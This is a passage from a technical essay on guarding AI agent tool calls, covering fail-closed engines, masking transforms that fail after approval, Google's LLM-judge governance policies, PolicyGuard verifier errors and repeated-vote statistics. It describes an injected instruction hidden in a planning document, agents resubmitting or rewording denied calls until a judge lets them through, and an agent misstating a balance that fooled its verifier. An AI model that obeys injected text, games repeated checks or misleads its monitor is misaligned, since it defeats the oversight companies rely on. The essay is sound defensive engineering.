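If the engine fails closed, an outage can stop every agent in the company. Escalating the affected calls to a person helps only if there are few such calls. The engine should also tell the agent whether a rule blocked the call or the check failed. Otherwise the agent may take an outage for a rule violation and start rewriting a good email when it only needed to wait.

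### A mask that fails after the approval

Suppose Rule D allows the finance email after masking, and the host program restarts during the hour a manager takes to approve it. The program rebuilds the call from the model's original text, expands the mailing list and runs the masking layer again, but the masking layer times out. Rule D allowed only the masked text, so its decision does not cover the rebuilt call.

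If the masking layer is a Claude Code hook with default settings, Claude Code discards the hook's output, including the rewrite. The email can then go through unmasked, even though it was approved on the assumption that it would be masked. After a failure, ACS applies no transform and also denies the call, which prevents the leak that skipping the transform alone would cause.

Comparing digests before execution would also catch the missing mask, since the unmasked text has a different digest. The engine could then safely run the mask again, because masking has no effect outside the call. If the mask fails again, the engine can rerun Rule D on the unmasked email. Rule D denies the email unless every recipient is a colleague.

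That last step doesn't work for every transform. If the expansion fails, Rules D and R check only the alias "finance-team", detect no outside address and allow the email.

| Transform that fails | What the rules then see | Safe response if a retry also fails |
|---|---|---|
| Masking the account number | The full number, which Rule D covers | Run the rules on the unmasked email |
| Masking phone numbers, with no rule about them | A phone number that no rule forbids | Block |
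| Expanding the alias | No outside address | Block |
| Shortening the subject line | A long subject line | Send it unshortened |

An engine can safely continue without a failed transform only if a later rule would catch the problem, or if the transform was never needed for safety. When installing the layer, somebody has to record which of these applies. Blocking is the better default for an unclassified transform.

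Escalating the email after a failed mask also needs care, because the reviewer would see the full account number. The prompt should include a notice that the mask failed, since a reviewer used to masked emails may not look for the number.

### Google's semantic governance policies

Google's semantic governance policies are a commercial example of using a language model as the judge. The product is in preview, according to Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call*. Companies write their rules in plain English, and a model applies them when an agent proposes a call, with no translation into code.

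Google Cloud describes the process:

1. The agent's model returns a response that proposes a tool call.
2. Agent Gateway, the enforcement point between the agent and its model, intercepts the response. It sends the proposed call, the company's rules and the conversation to the judge.
3. The judge checks whether the call matches what the user asked for.
4. The judge also checks whether the call follows the company's rules.
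5. If the call passes both checks, the response reaches the agent unchanged. If either check fails, the agent receives a denial message instead of the tool call.

In Google's example, a finance agent is allowed to send unreleased quarterly results only to company addresses. The judge allows an email to the company's controller and denies one to an outside investor. The agent also reads a planning document with hidden text telling it to delete some drafts. The judge denies the deletion because the user never asked for it.

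This check against the user's request needs no written rule and is on by default. Unlike fixed rules, it could catch attacks that no policy author has thought of. It could also block a useful step that the user didn't mention, so Google lets companies turn it off.

Because the judge runs before the response reaches the agent, it can't check changes that the agent's software makes later. If a hook expands "finance-team" after this check, the judge has approved an email to an alias, so the company would still need to run Rules D and R on the final addresses.

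#### Varying verdicts and missing facts

Deepti Sehrawat, a software engineer at Google, warns in Help Net Security's report that verdicts "may vary" because a language model produces them. She recommends using the policies alongside other controls and trying them first in dry run mode, where the judge logs its verdicts without blocking anything.

Sehrawat also advises including in the agent's instructions any fact that a policy depends on, such as the date of an earnings release. If the company postpones the release and nobody updates the instructions, the judge may allow an email too early. Running the judge again would not help, because it would read the same wrong date.

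The wording of a rule matters too. Google Cloud advises against weak phrases such as "try to avoid" and against setting different limits for an agent and for one of its tools. A model given two limits may follow either one, whereas a program comparing numbers applies the limit in its code.

#### Streamed responses

The judge doesn't evaluate streamed responses, which arrive piece by piece as the model writes them. According to Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*, streaming can result in an error or no verdict, so developers should call the model without it. Users then see nothing until the response is complete.

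A missing verdict is more dangerous than an error that alerts the developer, because the call may run without anyone noticing that the judge never checked it. Google's sample configuration sets `failOpen` to false, but this presumably covers only checks that start and then break, not requests that never reach the judge. A request can also miss the judge because its web path isn't on the gateway's list. A company can test for both gaps by having the agent propose a harmless call that one of the company's policies forbids.

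Google's *Driving Developer Excellence* reports that the company also revised the sample code for Model Armor, its filter for prompts and responses, to fail closed, and added guidance on the tradeoff between security and delay.

### Evidence on how model judges err

*PolicyGuard* gives some evidence on how reliable model judges are, although it didn't test its verifier repeatedly on identical calls. The verifier ran at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model favor its most likely next word. With GPT 5.4 as both agent and verifier, the system solved 70%, 74%, 70% and 70% of airline tasks in four separate runs. The agent or the simulated customer could have caused the differences, so they don't measure how often the verdict alone would change.

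The researchers' review of individual mistakes is more informative. In one case, the agent claimed that a gift card had a $200 balance, enough to cover a $192 fare difference. The verifier approved the call, but the booking system rejected the payment because the balance was too low. In another, a verifier approved a booking on a flight that didn't exist on that date. Both verifiers relied on the agent's claim instead of a tool result, and a second run on the same conversation would probably have repeated the mistake.

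The verifier can also be too strict. In one task with Gemini 2.5 Pro, it required a formal offer of travel insurance, including the price and benefits, after the customer had declined insurance. The guarded agent solved this task in two of four attempts, while the unguarded agent solved it every time.

A rule engine doesn't remove this variation if one of its inputs comes from a model. ACS lets a model label the call before the policy runs. Microsoft promises the same verdict for the same inputs, which include the model's label. Suppose a policy denies any email that the model labels "confidential". If the label changes between two runs, so does the verdict. Storing the label with the verdict lets an investigator reproduce the decision, but the label may still be wrong.

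### Asking the judge more than once

Suppose a judge wrongly allows 5% of bad calls and wrongly denies 5% of good ones. If each run makes independent mistakes, the effect of three runs depends on how the company combines them. The chance that at least one run allows a bad call is

1 − (1 − 0.05)³ = 14.3%

and the chance that all three allow it is

0.05³ = 0.0125%

The same calculation gives the rates for good calls, with allow and deny swapped.

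| Rule for combining the runs | Bad calls allowed | Good calls denied |
|---|---|---|
| One run only | 5% | 5% |
| One allow out of three is enough | 14.3% | 0.01% |
| Majority of three | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| All three must allow | 0.01% | 14.3% |

Requiring all three runs to allow the call makes leaks very rare but blocks about one legitimate call in seven. A majority vote reduces both kinds of error, though it takes at least two runs and often three.

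A company can unintentionally let a call through on a single allow, even after earlier denials. If the agent may resubmit a denied call, each attempt gives the judge another chance to allow it by mistake, and after 14 attempts a bad call is more likely than not to have gotten through. The re-evaluation loop can have the same effect. If a denied email is slightly rewritten and rechecked until it is allowed, it goes out even when the rewrite didn't fix the problem.

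The engine can store each denial with a digest of the call and return the same denial if the agent submits that call again. The agent could get around this by changing one word of the call, so the engine also needs a limit on denials per task, after which it escalates to a person. Retrying after a timeout is different, because the judge hasn't returned a verdict.

#### Why the errors are probably not independent

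Three runs of one model share the same training, instructions and evidence, so their errors may not be independent. Suppose 4% of bad calls fool the judge every time, while each of the others fools it about 1% of the time. The average error is still 5%. Requiring three allows lets through 4.0% of bad calls, compared with 0.01% if the errors were independent, because the extra runs don't catch the calls that always fool the judge. Accepting any one allow lets through 7.0%, compared with 14.3% if the errors were independent.

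The false approvals in *PolicyGuard* look like this kind of repeated error. Another possible source is the checklist in the verifier's instructions, which a model had generated from the airline's policy. The checklist gave some customers three free bags where the policy gave them four. Every run would include the same wrong number, although the original policy was also in the prompt.

Using a different model for the second check may help, but the same false claim from the agent can still mislead both models. Giving the second check different evidence is probably more useful. For the gift card, a short program could have caught the error by reading the balance from the booking system and comparing it with the fare.

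Before turning on enforcement, a company can measure the problem in its own system by saving a few hundred calls, having people label them, and running the judge ten times on each. A vote could help on calls with mixed verdicts. If the judge gets a call wrong all ten times, the company needs a clearer rule or better evidence.

### The cost of each recheck

Rule engines are fast enough to run many times. Yuan and colleagues' firewall, for example, needed about 8 milliseconds per call. Vercel's adapter can run the policy inside the application, which avoids a network request, or send each decision to a separate server. The server is slower but makes it easier to update the policy without restarting the application.

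Model judges take much longer. With GPT 5.4, *PolicyGuard* added 13 seconds to the average airline task, and its verifier checked 247 calls in 200 conversations. That suggests very roughly ten seconds per verdict, about a thousand times as long as the firewall's check. The comparison is uneven because the 13 seconds include extra conversation after blocked calls, but the gap is still large enough to affect the design.

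Google's setup guide doesn't list a typical delay for its judge, but customers can trace how long each request takes. One sample verdict on a refund used 1,859 tokens (the pieces of text that models process and providers charge for), of which only 43 were the judge's answer. Running the judge three times would cost about three times as much, unless the provider charges less for repeated input.

A smaller verifier model saves some money but makes more mistakes. When *PolicyGuard* replaced the GPT 5.4 verifier with GPT 5.4-mini, the cost per attempt fell by about 13%. The share of airline tasks solved on all four attempts fell from 58% to 52%, which was still above the 46% for an agent with no guard.

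| When to check again | Rule engine | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| After each transform | Yes | No, wait until the call has settled |
| When a person's approval arrives hours later | Yes | Yes, if the conversation or the rules have changed |
| Just before the tool runs | Yes | No, compare the call with the version it judged |
| To take a vote on the same call | No, the answer would be the same | Only for rare calls with serious consequences |

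A slow judge is a poor choice for the final check because the facts can change while it is working. A rule that reads the partner list in a few milliseconds leaves much less time for them to change.

For the finance email, the engine could expand the list, mask the number and run Rules D and R until the call stops changing. The model judge would then review the final text once, and only if the rules had allowed the call. Just before sending, the enforcement point would compare the digest and run Rule R again. The judge would delay the email by about ten seconds, and all the other steps together would add well under a second.
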